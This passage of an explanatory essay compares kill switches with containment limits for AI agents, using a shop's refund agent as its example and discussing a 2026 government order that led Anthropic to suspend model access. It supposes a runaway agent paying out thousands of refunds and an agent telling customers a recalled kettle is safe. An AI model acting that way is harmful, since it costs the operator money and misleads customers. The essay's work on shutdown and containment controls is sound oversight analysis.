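When the shop halts its agent, the model continues to serve everyone else. A government or supplier that withdraws the model stops work at thousands of companies whose agents may have caused no harm. Some controls fall between these two. For instance, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) has introduced a product that lets a business quickly control access to AI models.

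An order to cut off some users can lead to a shutdown for everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the restriction later that month. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the episode is evidence that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

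The order also shows that an operator can restrict a shutoff to one group only if the system already has data on who belongs to it. The shop, for example, couldn't stop refunds only for new customers if its agent had no way to check when an account was opened.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown imposed from outside. The shop's plan could include a tested fallback model and enough staff to handle urgent cases. The shop wants the fallback to take over after an outside shutdown, but not after it stops its own agent, so the harness needs to record why the model is unavailable.

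### Would containment be better?

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, 2026) favours containment over kill switches. Containment means limiting in advance what an agent can reach and how much it can do. Its main advantage over a switch is that it works before anyone notices a fault. Suppose the shop's refund service accepts no more than five refunds a minute from the agent, well above the normal average of 0.7. A runaway agent could then pay 600 refunds, instead of 7,200, during the two hours it takes to decide on a shutoff, and the shop would lose at most £22,800 instead of £273,600.

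Some of Hall's interviewees also doubt that a single switch is the right idea. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School prefers to describe a set of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and says they depend on companies having the right policies in advance. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute thinks the switch metaphor is too simple because so many connected technologies are involved.

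The case against relying on containment alone is that a limit only slows the harm. With a limit of five refunds a minute, the agent could still pay 7,200 refunds in 24 hours, as many as it would have paid in two hours without the limit. A lower limit would block some genuine refunds on busy days. Limits also cover only harms that someone anticipated. An agent that stays within its refund limit could still be telling customers that a recalled kettle is safe to use, and the shop would have to stop the agent.

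A switch is also easy to add for a company that runs its own agent. Vermeer calls a worldwide cutoff almost impossible but a local one probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, and believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents so far. The case for containment is strongest when nobody knows where a system is running. The shop knows where its agent runs and can use both a refund limit, which caps its hourly losses, and a switch, which determines how long they continue.
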